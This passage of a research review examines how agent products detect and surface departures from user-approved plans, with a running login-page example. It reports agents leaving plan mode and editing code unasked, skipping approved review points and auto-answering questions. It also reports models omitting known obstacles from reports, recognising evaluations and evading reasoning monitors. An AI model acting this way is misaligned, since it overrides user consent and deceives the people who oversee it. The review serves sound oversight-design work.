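People often change how they work after discovering that an agent has failed. Mittal and colleagues asked their survey participants what they had done, or would do, after each failure. The most common long-term change was rewriting the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the measures people described. Others restricted the agent's permissions, especially after it had exceeded its authority, or checked its work by hand, especially after it had misreported what it did.

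One participant looked at the full code diff, discarded the agent's changes and redid the fix themselves. After that, they routinely read diffs before accepting code instead of trusting the agent's summary. They rated the failure as only slightly serious and were still fairly willing to delegate similar work, so a failure that a user rates as minor can still cause quite a lot of extra work.

People who had experienced a failure were more likely to change their instructions or do more checking, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to suggest restricting permissions. In the login case, an instruction such as "Tell me before replacing a library" would address the right problem, but the agent might not follow it. Reading diffs works only if the developer keeps doing it, and that habit may fade. Felder and colleagues cite evidence that people who repeatedly review agents' pull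 requests approve more of them over time and leave fewer comments on the code.

### Comparing the ways to show a change

No published study appears to have directly compared a plan diff, a replaced task list and an inline notice (a short message in the conversation), so there is only indirect evidence about which would work best. Some participants in the Magentic-UI trial wanted clearer plan changes. Some of the six people who tried an early version of Venkatesan and colleagues' Plover found its diff labels inaccurate or unhelpful.

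These preferences can be a poor guide to what people will notice. Participants ranked the Specification display highest on average, but the later interface based on it didn't help people catch more wrong answers.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give developers the approved login plan, have library A fail and let the agent carry on. One group would see the old list replaced, another would see a diff, a third would get a one-sentence message about library A, and a fourth would get no notice. The researchers would then ask everyone what had changed and whether they would have objected.

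Participants would need another task to do at the same time, since people who only watch the display would make every design look better than it is. The test should also include some trivial changes, to show whether people start ignoring a display that changes too often. It should also include the shorter login plan, where only the inline notice could reveal the change.

Users would probably be least likely to notice a change when the product replaces the old list of steps with a new one. A diff should help users who look at it. A message might be noticed more often, but in a long session it may scroll out of sight before anyone reads it. A product could avoid that by keeping the message on screen until the user dismisses it, while the agent keeps working.

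## Do users see and weigh the question when the work stops?

A blocking notice, unlike a passive one, keeps the agent from getting further ahead while the user is looking elsewhere. But the pause protects users only if they see the question, understand it and think about it. If the login developer presses Enter without reading, the agent writes its own rate limiter, just as it would have without asking. The developer may even be worse off, because their approval is now on record.

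Re-approval depends on this more than other prompts do, because the main argument for it was about consent.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. It gave the figure when describing "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and it built the action classifier in response. By August, Anthropic was reporting an acceptance rate of 97%.

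These approval rates alone can't show that people are careless. Most of an agent's requests are probably routine, so a careful user should approve most of them. A developer who reads every prompt and refuses the seven in 100 that ask for something unwise has the same 93% approval rate as one who reads nothing and refuses seven in 100 more or less at random.

The rates also leave out people who have turned off the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed.

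Anthropic's study of paid testers is better evidence, because the planted command was clearly dangerous and the right answer was to refuse. The testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved more than four in five of the commands even at the start.

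These figures all concern single actions. An agent that asked again only when its plan changed might ask once or twice in a session. Users might also give a revised plan more thought than a shell command, since they reject plans far more often than they reject commands.

A revised plan arrives mid-task, when the developer may already have answered 50 prompts. Felder and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who said that, after so many confirmations, they had fallen into a habit of "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" and no longer talked the plan over with the agent. Prompts that users find needless, like the shopping-cart approvals in the Magentic-UI trial, probably strengthen the habit. Nobody seems to have measured how people answer a question about a changed plan.

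### Careful with code, quick with prompts

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found little sign that developers who review code carefully also read prompts carefully. They recruited people through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through the research platform Prolific. They discarded nearly two thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly.

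About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these 105 people, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other developers, the figure was 65 of 97 (67%). The difference could be due to chance.

The 61% sounds worse than it is because it includes anyone who was relaxed about at least one of the seven kinds of action in the survey. The share of all respondents who were relaxed about a particular kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving a familiar, harmless action without much thought can also be sensible. The figures are self-reported, and the researchers didn't ask which actions people had already allowed through their settings.

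Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people review actions more closely. Of the respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such problem. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

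Developers who inspected code diffs were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings, without a close look. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. That's plausible, and it would be a reason to show a plan diff in a re-approval request, but careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to look closely before approving.

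The survey gives some reason to think that developers would take a question about a changed plan seriously. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% had stepped in because of a risky command. Among those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested, which was the login developer's problem, 59% wanted it to check in when it departed from the original plan, compared with 34% of everyone else.

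### What the question contains

Some prompts are hard to answer well even when the user reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

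People also look at different parts of a prompt. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 31.8% of participants checked the file named in a request and 25.2% focused on the command or title. A login developer who checked the file would notice that the agent was asking to edit the shared configuration. But the developer couldn't tell from either the file name or the command that the agent had given up on library A.

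*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that diff previews and plans give users the most information. Prompts for single commands are the most common kind, but they often show only the raw command. A re-approval request that showed the old plan beside the new one would be among the more informative designs.

Users don't necessarily pay more attention when they get more information, though. Six of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed or rushed their plan reviews, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. They often expected to inspect the code later or be able to undo it, which is reasonable up to a point. But one of them said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

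### Whether taking part improves the result

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested what happens when people can correct an agent's plan and actions. They recruited 248 people online to use an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights. One group could edit the plan before the agent started. Another could check each action when the agent reached it, then approve it, give feedback or choose a different action. A third group could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

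The researchers expected each kind of involvement to improve the results and to help people trust the agent only when it deserved trust. The experiment supported none of their four hypotheses.

The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and counted a person's trust as well placed if the person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a plan rated lower. In all four groups, people's trust was well placed about 50% of the time on average, no better than chance. Three of the six tasks began with a plan that looked plausible but was flawed. Most people trusted these plans, and only 3% to 27% of each group judged them correctly.

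Editing made some plans better and others worse. In a currency task, the agent's plan combined two transactions into one step, so it always missed one of them. No one succeeded without editing the plan, while 10% to 13% succeeded in the groups that could edit it. But the three plans that began with a perfect rating got worse on average when people could change them. In an alarm-setting task, success fell from 95% with no user involvement to 75% when people could edit the plan but not check the actions.

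The task most relevant to changes during the work was planning a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could check each action, success rose from 6% to 23% in the groups that couldn't edit the plan, and from 3% to 22% in those that could. So stopping at the right moment helped people catch a bad choice, but more than three quarters of them still ended up with the wrong trip.

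The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is very weak by current standards. A current agent would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so users would have less to correct and more chances to make a good plan worse. The participants also had no real money or travel at stake. The low success rates therefore aren't a good guide to today's products, but the finding that people trust plausible plans may well still hold.

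Felder and colleagues ran a more recent experiment with 16 developers and current models. Each developer reviewed one plan in Waypoint, which displays assumptions and checks separately, and one in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Reviewing and revising took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it, including the agent's revision time. With Waypoint, the developers made more separate comments and requests (83 compared with 54), and more of them concerned tests and what the software should do.

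They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan without further changes, rating their willingness 3.88 out of 5 compared with 3.38. But they did no better on a short quiz about the project and the plan, though with three questions and 16 people, the quiz could easily have failed to detect a real difference. A better display seems to get people to engage with a plan, but there is less evidence that it helps them understand what they are approving.

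Felder and colleagues tested approval before work starts, when the developer has set aside time for it. The login developer would get the second question while doing something else, and might not have 18 minutes to spare.

### Reaching someone who has left the desk

The developer may be at lunch when library A fails. Claude Code sends an alert when it finishes a task or pauses for a permission prompt and the user seems to be away. According to Anthropic's guide to terminal settings, what the user gets by default depends on which terminal program they use:

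| Terminal | Default alert |
|---|---|
| Ghostty, Kitty | Desktop notification |
| iTerm2 | Desktop notification, if the user has turned on iTerm2's alerts |
| Apple Terminal | No sound; at most a window flash or a bouncing Dock icon |
| Others | Nothing |

Many developers will therefore hear nothing unless they change a setting. They can turn on a terminal bell or write a hook, a command that Claude Code runs at a chosen point, to play a sound or display a message. Anthropic warns that its example hook for macOS fails silently if the program displaying the message doesn't have permission to send notifications. Some terminals can also display each session's status, such as working, waiting for the user or done.

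Claude Code can forward permission prompts to someone away from the computer through a channel, which connects a session to another service such as Telegram or Discord. If the channel supports it, the user can approve or refuse remotely. This is useful for a simple command, but a developer answering on a phone would find it harder to judge whether home-made security code was acceptable, because they would probably want to look at the project first.

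Codex can also send a desktop notification or sound a bell. *Codex CLI Agent Notifications* (2026), a guide from April, lists two events that trigger an alert: a request for permission to use a tool, and the end of the agent's turn, when it is waiting for input. If the login agent asked about library A in an ordinary message, it would end its turn. Codex would presumably then send the same kind of alert as for finished work, and a developer who assumed the job was done might not hurry back.

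### When nobody answers

When a user doesn't answer, a product can keep waiting, stop the task or choose for the user. LangGraph waits indefinitely. Claude Code's non-interactive mode, which developers use for scripts and unattended jobs, disables multiple-choice questions and plan approval so that a session never stalls. An agent in this mode can't stop for re-approval in the usual way, even if the developer would have wanted it to.

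In July 2026, some users found that Claude Code was also choosing for them in ordinary sessions. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) describes a developer whose agent asked which of several approaches they preferred, then picked one and started work while they were still thinking. This happened three times before the developer discovered that Claude Code now answered its own questions after 60 seconds.

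Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting* explains that the `askUserQuestionTimeout` setting lets a user choose a delay, such as five minutes, after which Claude Code continues with whichever option is selected at that moment. Each user has to choose the delay in their own settings. Claude Code ignores the setting in a project's files, so a team can't use those files to make the agent wait for everyone.

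Codex may do something similar. Aident's *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, a post on a company blog, says that questions in Codex's plan mode resolve automatically after 60 seconds, and explains how to keep them open. It acknowledges that an unattended task without a timeout can wait forever, and recommends allowing defaults only where they are harmless.

An agent that wants to change its plan should probably wait for an answer unless the choice is minor. If it is deciding whether to call a test file "login" or "sign-in", it can reasonably pick one after a minute. If it wants to replace a security library, a minute without a reply is no evidence that the developer would accept the change. A developer who is considering the question may well need longer than that, so a short timeout is most likely to override the people who take the question seriously.

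In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a Cursor user describes getting up to ten questions at once and running out of time before answering them all. The user lost the answers they had already written, and Cursor told the model that they had chosen to skip the questions. That message could lead the agent to act as if the user had no preference, when the user had only run out of time.

The screen can also mislead users. *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* reports that questions stayed visible after the timeout. Users could still select answers, but submitting them did nothing, and new messages waited in a queue until the user pressed Stop. A developer working on login could choose "Use library B", see no error and think the choice was settled.

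Cursor's staff confirmed one cause of false skip messages in *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*. If the connection to the server dropped while a question was open, Cursor lost track of the question and the agent received a message that the user had skipped it. The code for reviewing commands and edits already handled dropped connections, but the code for questions didn't.

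The user who reported the bug worked around it by telling the agent to ignore the skip message, ask the question again as ordinary text and end its turn. This worked because an agent that has ended its turn does nothing until the user writes back. The method is crude, but it doesn't depend on a timer or an open connection.

### Pauses that failed before the first approval

Several reports describe agents that started work before the user had approved any plan. These cases show how a product can wrongly treat something other than approval as consent, though they aren't departures from an approved plan.

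In *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing*, from March 2026 or later, a Cursor user discussing a heading for the plan document wrote "let's use it", meaning that the agent should add the heading. The agent instead carried out the whole plan and changed the project's files. Cursor's staff asked about a setting that lets the agent switch modes by itself and couldn't reproduce the fault, but later said that an update had addressed it.

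The user suggested that Cursor block edits until someone presses the "Build" button, which would be more reliable than teaching the agent which phrases count as approval. A second approval could easily be ambiguous in the same way. If the login agent proposed its own rate limiter and the developer replied "Sounds good, but is there a library B?", the agent might take "Sounds good" as a yes.

Cursor's staff have also acknowledged that when a plan-mode question times out, the agent can keep working instead of waiting. As a workaround, they suggested a written rule telling the agent never to edit files in plan mode. They admitted that this wasn't perfect, and it works only if the model follows the rule.

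A similar problem occurred in version 0.0.411 of GitHub's Copilot CLI. A user in plan mode asked the agent to check a logging system and explain what needed doing. The agent found a real bug, left plan mode without asking and edited the code. The change had reached the project's main branch before the user realised. The fix was correct, but the user had expected to decide whether to make it.

A case in version 0.0.416 is less clear. The user typed "Implement the new feature" and a further instruction into the feedback box of the plan approval prompt, and the agent complied. Many people would read that as permission. But Copilot's instructions told the agent to suggest leaving plan mode first, and the user had expected to leave it manually. Putting a feedback box beside an approval button makes such misunderstandings more likely, because the product must determine whether the text is a comment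 on the plan or an order to begin.

### Review points that the agent skipped

An agent can also skip a pause that the approved plan calls for. In *Enforce review checkpoints with user in plan*, freddydumont describes asking a coding agent to divide a large change into units and stop for review after each one. The agent included these reviews in the plan, but after the user approved it, the agent finished all the work without stopping. Skipping the reviews was a departure from the approved plan, and it removed the user's chance to catch any other departures.

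When freddydumont asked what had happened, the agent said that the plan required it to stop, but that it had followed other instructions in the session, which told it to execute the approved plan, keep going until the work was complete and not ask for confirmation. This explanation is plausible, since developers of a product designed to finish long tasks have good reason to include such instructions, though an agent's explanation of its own behaviour can be wrong.

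freddydumont proposed adding a choice to the approval menu, so that a user could accept the plan and have the agent carry it out "in supervised mode". The harness could then hold the agent at each review point until the user answered. For the login page, a plan could include the line "Stop and ask if library A can't be installed", and the harness could enforce it by refusing to run the next step if the installation failed.

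## Can the product tell that the agent has left the plan?

Nearly every notice described so far depends on the agent to revise its task list or send a message. A review point written into the plan is an exception, because the harness can be set to stop there. But most departures are unexpected, so something has to detect them before the product can show a notice.

A product could detect a departure from the plan in three main ways. The agent can report its own change, the harness can check each action against a fixed boundary such as a list of files or websites, or a separate process can compare the agent's work with the plan.

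### Relying on the agent's own report

The agent is in the best position to explain a departure. When library A fails, the model receives the error message and chooses the replacement, so the agent can describe both in a sentence. It can also leave out trivial changes, such as a different name for a test file.

The model may not recognise that it has departed from the plan, especially if the step was only "Add a rate limit". It may also have the relevant information and fail to give it to the user. This failure causes many of the false accounts that users describe on Reddit.

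OpenAI found a similar problem in its newest models in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, the models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under the heading "Blocker Deception". The card's summary, as relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the models as more likely to omit "known obstacles" when reporting their work, so they hadn't simply failed to notice the obstacles.

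In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) relays a report in The New Stack that OpenAI's tests showed Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen points out that the comparison isn't clear from the headline alone. A doubling is also hard to interpret without the starting rate, since a rise from 1% to 2% would matter much less than a rise from 20% to 40%.

OpenAI reports that adding instructions to Codex substantially reduces the omissions. This suggests that the models can report obstacles when instructed to. Another product that runs the same models would presumably need its own instructions.

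Tests could understate the problem. Mowshowitz also relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was in an evaluation. If a model reports its work more carefully in a test, it will omit more in ordinary use than the test suggests. That may not have happened here, but the possibility is a reason not to make the agent's own report the only trigger.

### Checking a fixed boundary

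A boundary check needs no cooperation from the model. Let *F* be the set of files that the plan allows the agent to change, and *T* the set that its next action would change. The harness can raise a notice whenever this subtraction leaves anything:

outside the boundary = *T* − *F*

For the login page, *F* might contain the login tests, the login file, the documentation and the project's list of packages. When the agent tries to edit the shared configuration file, subtracting *F* leaves that file, so the harness can stop the edit before it happens. The check works even if the agent doesn't realize that the edit departs from the plan.

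This check is less reliable for the home-made rate limiter. The harness detects the code if the agent puts it in a new file, but not if the agent adds it to the login file, where every edit is within the boundary. Whether the developer hears about the new security code would therefore depend on where the agent saved it.

A boundary check also can't detect a skipped step, because there is no action to check. The agent could leave out the documentation, or write the tests last, without touching a forbidden file. A list of websites would similarly miss the hotel terms for the wrong week.

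Some actions, such as running a script, don't show in advance which files they will change. The harness can compare the project's files before and after the command, but this detects a change only after it has happened. A stricter method is to run the agent in an environment where it can't write to files outside the list.

False alarms are likely if the list is too short. Few people would think to mention a lock file, which records exact package versions, in a plan, but installing a package often changes it. Running tests can also create temporary files. A developer who kept getting notices about these files might widen the boundary to the whole project, and then the edit to the shared configuration wouldn't trigger a notice either. A file-by-file plan, like the ones HULA required engineers to approve, would give the harness a better list to start from.

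### Aligning the plan with the record

A separate process can check the whole sequence of work instead of one action at a time. Process mining, a field that uses software records to study how organisations work, has a method for this called conformance checking. A hospital might use it to compare the treatment patients received with the treatment its procedures specify.

In its common form, the method compares a planned sequence with a recorded one and looks for the alignment with the fewest unmatched steps. An unmatched planned step counts as skipped, and an unmatched recorded step counts as extra.

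Suppose that the login agent follows the same course as before but forgets to update the documentation. The record includes its attempt to install library A. The best alignment is:

| Approved plan | Recorded work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write login tests | Write login tests | 0 |
| Install library A | Install library A | 0 |
| Add a rate limit to the login file | Add a rate limit to the login file | 0 |
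| None | Edit the shared configuration file | 1 |
| Run the tests | Run the tests | 0 |
| Update the documentation | None | 1 |

The total cost is 2. To turn this into a score, the process can divide it by the cost if nothing had matched, which is 10 because the plan and the record have five steps each:

fitness = 1 − 2/10 = 0.8

The check found the extra edit and the missing documentation. But it missed the most important change, the replacement of library A with custom code, because step 3 has the same name in both columns.

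The second row is also misleading, because the installation failed. A stricter record would include only steps that succeeded. "Install library A" would then count as skipped, the cost would rise to 3, and the developer would at least have a clue that the method had changed. Under the shorter plan, which never mentioned a library, even the stricter record would not show this change.

Two runs can also get the same alignment score even though one departs from the plan in a much more important way. If the agent had completed all five planned steps but written the tests after the rate limit, the alignment would count the tests once as skipped and once as extra, for a score of 2. An unapproved configuration change and missing documentation together also score 2. A team could give the steps different weights, for example 5 for an edit to shared configuration and 1 for a change of order, but it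 would have to choose the weights before knowing what would go wrong.

An alignment can trigger a notice about an extra step during the work, but it can identify some skipped steps only in time for the final report. The process can flag the configuration edit as soon as it appears in the record, because no remaining step matches it. Documentation is the last step, so the process can't call it missing until the agent finishes.

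All of this assumes that the record uses the plan's names for things. A coding agent's record consists of commands and file edits, so software has to decide which step of the plan each one belongs to. A second model could do this and might also recognise that home-made code isn't what the developer expected. However, the action classifier's mistakes about consent suggest that this kind of judgement can be difficult for a model.

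A second model should probably check the agent's actions as well as its reasoning. Mowshowitz relays OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An edit to the configuration file appears in the record regardless of what the agent writes about it.

### How closely coding agents follow a plan

Liu and colleagues used a method closely related to conformance checking to analyse 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a research coding agent, with four models and eight variations of the plan. The tasks came from two benchmarks of real software problems, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro.

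Software sorted each action into the standard plan's four phases (finding the bug, reproducing it, patching and validation), and the researchers then calculated three scores between 0 and 1:

coverage = planned phases that appear ÷ planned phases

order = most phases that first appear in the planned order ÷ planned phases

fidelity = planned phases ÷ (planned phases + other kinds of phase that appear)

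Overall compliance is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so a high score on one can't fully make up for a low score on another. If each step of the login plan counted as a phase, the run in the table would get 4/5 for coverage, 4/5 for order and 5/6 for fidelity, or about 0.81 overall. The missing documentation lowers both coverage and order. An unplanned phase counts only once however often the agent repeats it, so ten edits to shared configuration would lower the score no more than one would.

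The software sorted actions into phases very well. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels matched the software's almost perfectly. But the four phases were fixed and easy to tell apart by rule. For instance, a new test counted as reproduction if it came before the first edit to the application's code and as validation if it came after. A product would need a new set of rules for every plan its users approved.

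The models departed from the plan in different ways. DeepSeek-V3 almost never added a phase, with a fidelity score of 0.99, but it often skipped phases or took them out of order. Devstral-small, a model specialised for coding, usually went through the phases in order but also did a lot of unplanned work. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction phase on easy problems and to follow the plan more closely on hard ones.

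Some of these departures were sensible. Much of the unplanned work by Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini was running the project's existing tests, which can help catch mistakes. When Liu and colleagues removed the reproduction phase from the plan, Devstral-small's successful runs covered every remaining phase but scored only 0.53 for fidelity. A product that notified users of each unplanned phase would have interrupted many of those runs, even though the agent went on to solve the problem.

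All four models solved more problems with the plan than without it, and two of them followed it significantly more closely in successful runs than in failed ones. But each model also solved between 11 and 34 problems only when it had no plan. Much of this was chance variation between runs, and accounting for it reduced the range to 4 to 16. In the cases the researchers inspected, the plan had led the model to write a faulty test for the bug, which it then kept trying to pass. Without a plan, the model skipped that test and wrote a correct patch, though it may have seen some of the solutions in training.

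On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps made DeepSeek-V3 more compliant and raised success rates for all the models. A reminder is easy to add and doesn't interrupt anyone, so it seems worth trying before adding more notices. But these models are much less capable than current ones, and the plan was a general routine that no user had approved. The 32 approved plans that Felder and colleagues tested are closer to the login case, but that is a much smaller sample.

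*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examines a different kind of instruction, the standing guidance that developers keep in a project's files for agents to read. The researchers could turn most of the explicit, observable instructions into scripts that measure whether an agent has complied. Agents followed the guidance more often than not, but they tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or essentially never. The type of instruction and the choice of agent both affected this split.

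This split suggests that it would be better to find the instructions that agents ignore and write checks for those than to decide what to check from an average compliance rate. Such checks could also catch the change of method that an alignment misses. For the login page, a script could look for library A in the project's list of packages when the agent finishes step 3, and raise a notice if it isn't there. Someone has to decide during planning that the library is worth checking, but the script doesn't depend on the name of the step.

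### Checking facts instead of steps

*Task-State Governance*, from October 2026, goes further and no longer checks the agent's work against the plan's steps. A list of steps shows what the agent intends to do, but not which facts have to remain true. In the paper's example, a user wants to postpone a project briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement must change, while a flight booking must stay as it is.

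The system, called TaskVM, therefore keeps three sets of facts about the applications the agent is using. The desired state contains the values the user wants, such as the briefing's new date. The preservation scope contains facts that must not change, such as the flight booking. The observed state contains what the applications currently show on screen. A task is valid only if both of these conditions hold:

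observed state satisfies desired state

observed state satisfies preservation scope

TaskVM doesn't let the agent declare its own work complete. A separate verifier, which has no access to the agent's reasoning, takes fresh screenshots and compares them with the two sets of requirements. It also looks for visible evidence that the agent made the change, so that a value that was already correct doesn't count as the agent's work. If someone else edits a record during the work, TaskVM marks the conflict and lets the user resolve it.

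When something goes wrong, the user also needs to know whether it can be fixed. TaskVM labels actions as reversible, irreversible or "compensatable", meaning that a further action can make up for the effect without removing it. For example, an agent can untick a box, but after sending a mistaken announcement it can only send a correction. Before a rollback, TaskVM shows the user which effects it can undo and which will remain.

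For the login page, the preservation scope could include "The shared configuration file is unchanged", and the desired state could include up-to-date documentation. A verifier would then catch both differences that the alignment found and ignore a harmless change of order. But if the desired state were only "The login page limits repeated attempts", the home-made code would satisfy it, so the developer would have to list library A as a requirement. In the hotel search, requiring the terms to match the requested dates would expose the agent's use of the wrong week, which checking against a list of websites can't do.

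The researchers tested TaskVM on 36 tasks in simulated applications and compared it with two simpler agents running on the same model, GPT-5.6-sol. A task counted as a full pass only if it met every relevant condition, including leaving protected fields alone:

| System | Full passes | Average share of conditions met | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskVM | 21 of 36 | 87.0% | 19,960 seconds |
| Agent acting directly | 18 of 36 | 76.1% | 9,010 seconds |
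| Agent with a written plan | 17 of 36 | 73.7% | 6,695 seconds |

A lead of three or four tasks out of 36 could easily be chance, so the errors are more informative. The agent that acted directly often stopped before an application had saved its changes, and the agent with a written plan altered neighbouring form fields when it replanned. Comparing step names would probably miss both errors, but checking the final screen can catch them.

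TaskVM took about nine minutes per task, compared with about four for the agent acting directly. Some of the extra time went on building TaskVM's list of facts and its interface, rather than on checking. The results measure the whole system, so they don't show how often the verifier missed a change or raised a false alarm.

In a second study, 37 people supervised recorded agent runs through both TaskVM and a chat interface. They rated their ability to correct and redirect the agent at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat, and their trust at 5.54 with TaskVM and 4.36 with chat. Eleven used TaskVM's rollback function, while two tried to roll back through chat.

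The evidence that they supervised the agent better is weak. When they had to step in, 12 of 35 scored attempts succeeded with each interface. The paper treats the equal rates as a check on the experiment's design, but they also mean that the extra trust didn't come with more successful corrections. Participants answered 85% of questions about the state of the work correctly with TaskVM and 73% with chat, but only eight people answered questions with both interfaces, too few to establish a difference.

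TaskVM has other limits. It can read only what is on the screen, so it might confirm that a booking page shows a new date without establishing that the airline has processed the change. It can miss a message that disappears within a second, and one window can cover the evidence in another. The verifier runs on the same model as the agent, so both may misread the same screen. TaskVM also protects only facts that somebody has listed. A developer who didn't realize that a login page could affect the shared configuration file wouldn't have listed it.

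### False alarms and missed departures

Even a fairly accurate trigger can produce mostly false alarms, because few of an agent's actions are departures that matter to the user. Suppose a developer's agent takes 200 actions in a run, and two are departures the developer would want to hear about. A trigger that catches both but also flags 2% of the other 198 will raise about six notices, four of them unnecessary. The developer might start dismissing notices before an important one arrives.

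The triggers tend to fail in different places:

| Trigger | Likely false alarms | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | Trivial changes, if instructions demand a report of everything | Changes the model doesn't recognise or leaves out |
| List of files or sites | Lock files, temporary files, harmless websites | A new method in an allowed file; skipped steps |
| Alignment with the plan | Useful extra tests; harmless changes of order | A new method under the same step name |
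| Check of facts | Changes made by colleagues; misread screens | Facts that nobody listed or that the screen doesn't show |

The agent's own report probably produces the fewest false alarms, but its misses are the hardest to discover, because the user sees no notice whether the agent followed the plan or failed to report a departure. A file list is dependable within its limits but more prone to false alarms, so it suits the few files where an unexpected change could do real damage and the developer can tolerate an occasional needless notice.

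Alignment is better suited to the end of the agent's work. A developer who is already reviewing the code can quickly dismiss a line about extra tests, and by then alignment can also identify missing steps. Using it to halt the agent would be harder to justify, because many of the unplanned phases in Liu and colleagues' runs were useful.

For library A, the failed installation may be the best trigger. Plover's check for a stuck agent would probably miss this case, but a failed command normally returns an error code, which the harness can detect without analyzing the source code or the plan's wording. Agents run many commands that fail for trivial reasons, so the harness should react only when the command belongs to a step the user approved and the agent moves on without a successful retry. It could then require the agent to state what it will do instead before making another edit.

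## How often is a check worth the interruption?

Even a product that detected every departure would have to decide when to stop and check with the user. Each check takes the user's attention and delays the agent. But if the user finds a mistake late, the agent has to redo every step it built on that mistake.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, turned this trade-off into a calculation and tested it on 48 people.

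### How people deal with an agent's mistakes

In an initial observational study, eight people used commercial and open-source agents for five tasks, such as booking travel, filling a shopping cart and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. They checked every step of the first task but only the final result of the others.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Checking everything was also unpopular, and one participant would rather have done the task themselves. One agent let people take control while it worked, but six participants said this kind of control still left them unsure when to look.

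When something went wrong, people usually went through four stages:

1. Confirmation: the user compares the result with what they wanted.
2. Diagnosis: if it looks wrong, the user reads through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
3. Correction: the user tells the agent how to fix it.
4. Redo: the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

People failed to identify an error in five of 40 attempts. They went on to diagnosis in the other 35 and to correction in 33. Two of the five failures involved hotel bookings, where it was hard to say what counted as an error because the agent might choose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. A working rate limiter that the developer didn't ask for is similarly hard to classify.

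The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's list of actions and what it had done. In one case, the list gave 4 July as the start date, but the screen showed 9 July. Anyone who checked only the list would have missed this.

### The model

Zhou and colleagues assume that a step is either right or wrong, and that one wrong step makes every later step wrong too. They then look for the schedule of checks with the lowest expected time. In slightly condensed notation, their formula is:

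*T*[*i*, *j*] = *c*<sub>j</sub> + *P* × *V*<sub>j</sub> + Σ *Q*<sub>m</sub> × (*D*<sub>m</sub> + *f*<sub>m</sub> + *R*<sub>m</sub> + *V*<sub>m−1</sub>)

The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *i* | The last step the user has confirmed |
| *j* | The step after which the agent next stops for a check |
| *m* | The first wrong step between them |
| *T*[*i*, *j*] | Expected time to finish the task from step *i* if the next check comes after step *j* |
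| *c*<sub>j</sub> | Time the user takes to confirm the result of step *j* |
| *p*<sub>m</sub> | Chance that the agent gets step *m* right |
| *P* | Chance that all steps from *i* + 1 to *j* are right: their values of *p* multiplied together |
| *Q*<sub>m</sub> | Chance that *m* is the first wrong step: the values of *p* for the steps between *i* and *m*, multiplied by 1 − *p*<sub>m</sub> |
| *D*<sub>m</sub> | Time the user takes to inspect steps *i* + 1 to *m* |
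| *f*<sub>m</sub> | Time the user takes to explain the correction |
| *R*<sub>m</sub> | Time the agent takes to redo steps *m* to *j* |
| *V*<sub>j</sub> | Lowest expected time to finish from step *j*, with the best choice of later checks; zero after the last step |

Every check takes the user's time. If everything is right, the task continues from step *j*. If not, the user and agent diagnose the error, correct it and redo the work, and the task continues from the last correct step. The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time under any schedule. A program works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check, to find the best next check from each step.

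### An example with two steps

Suppose an agent has two steps left and needs 60 seconds for each. The user takes 10 seconds to confirm a result and, when something is wrong, 5 seconds to inspect each step. We can leave out the time for explaining corrections, because every error needs an explanation no matter when the user finds it.

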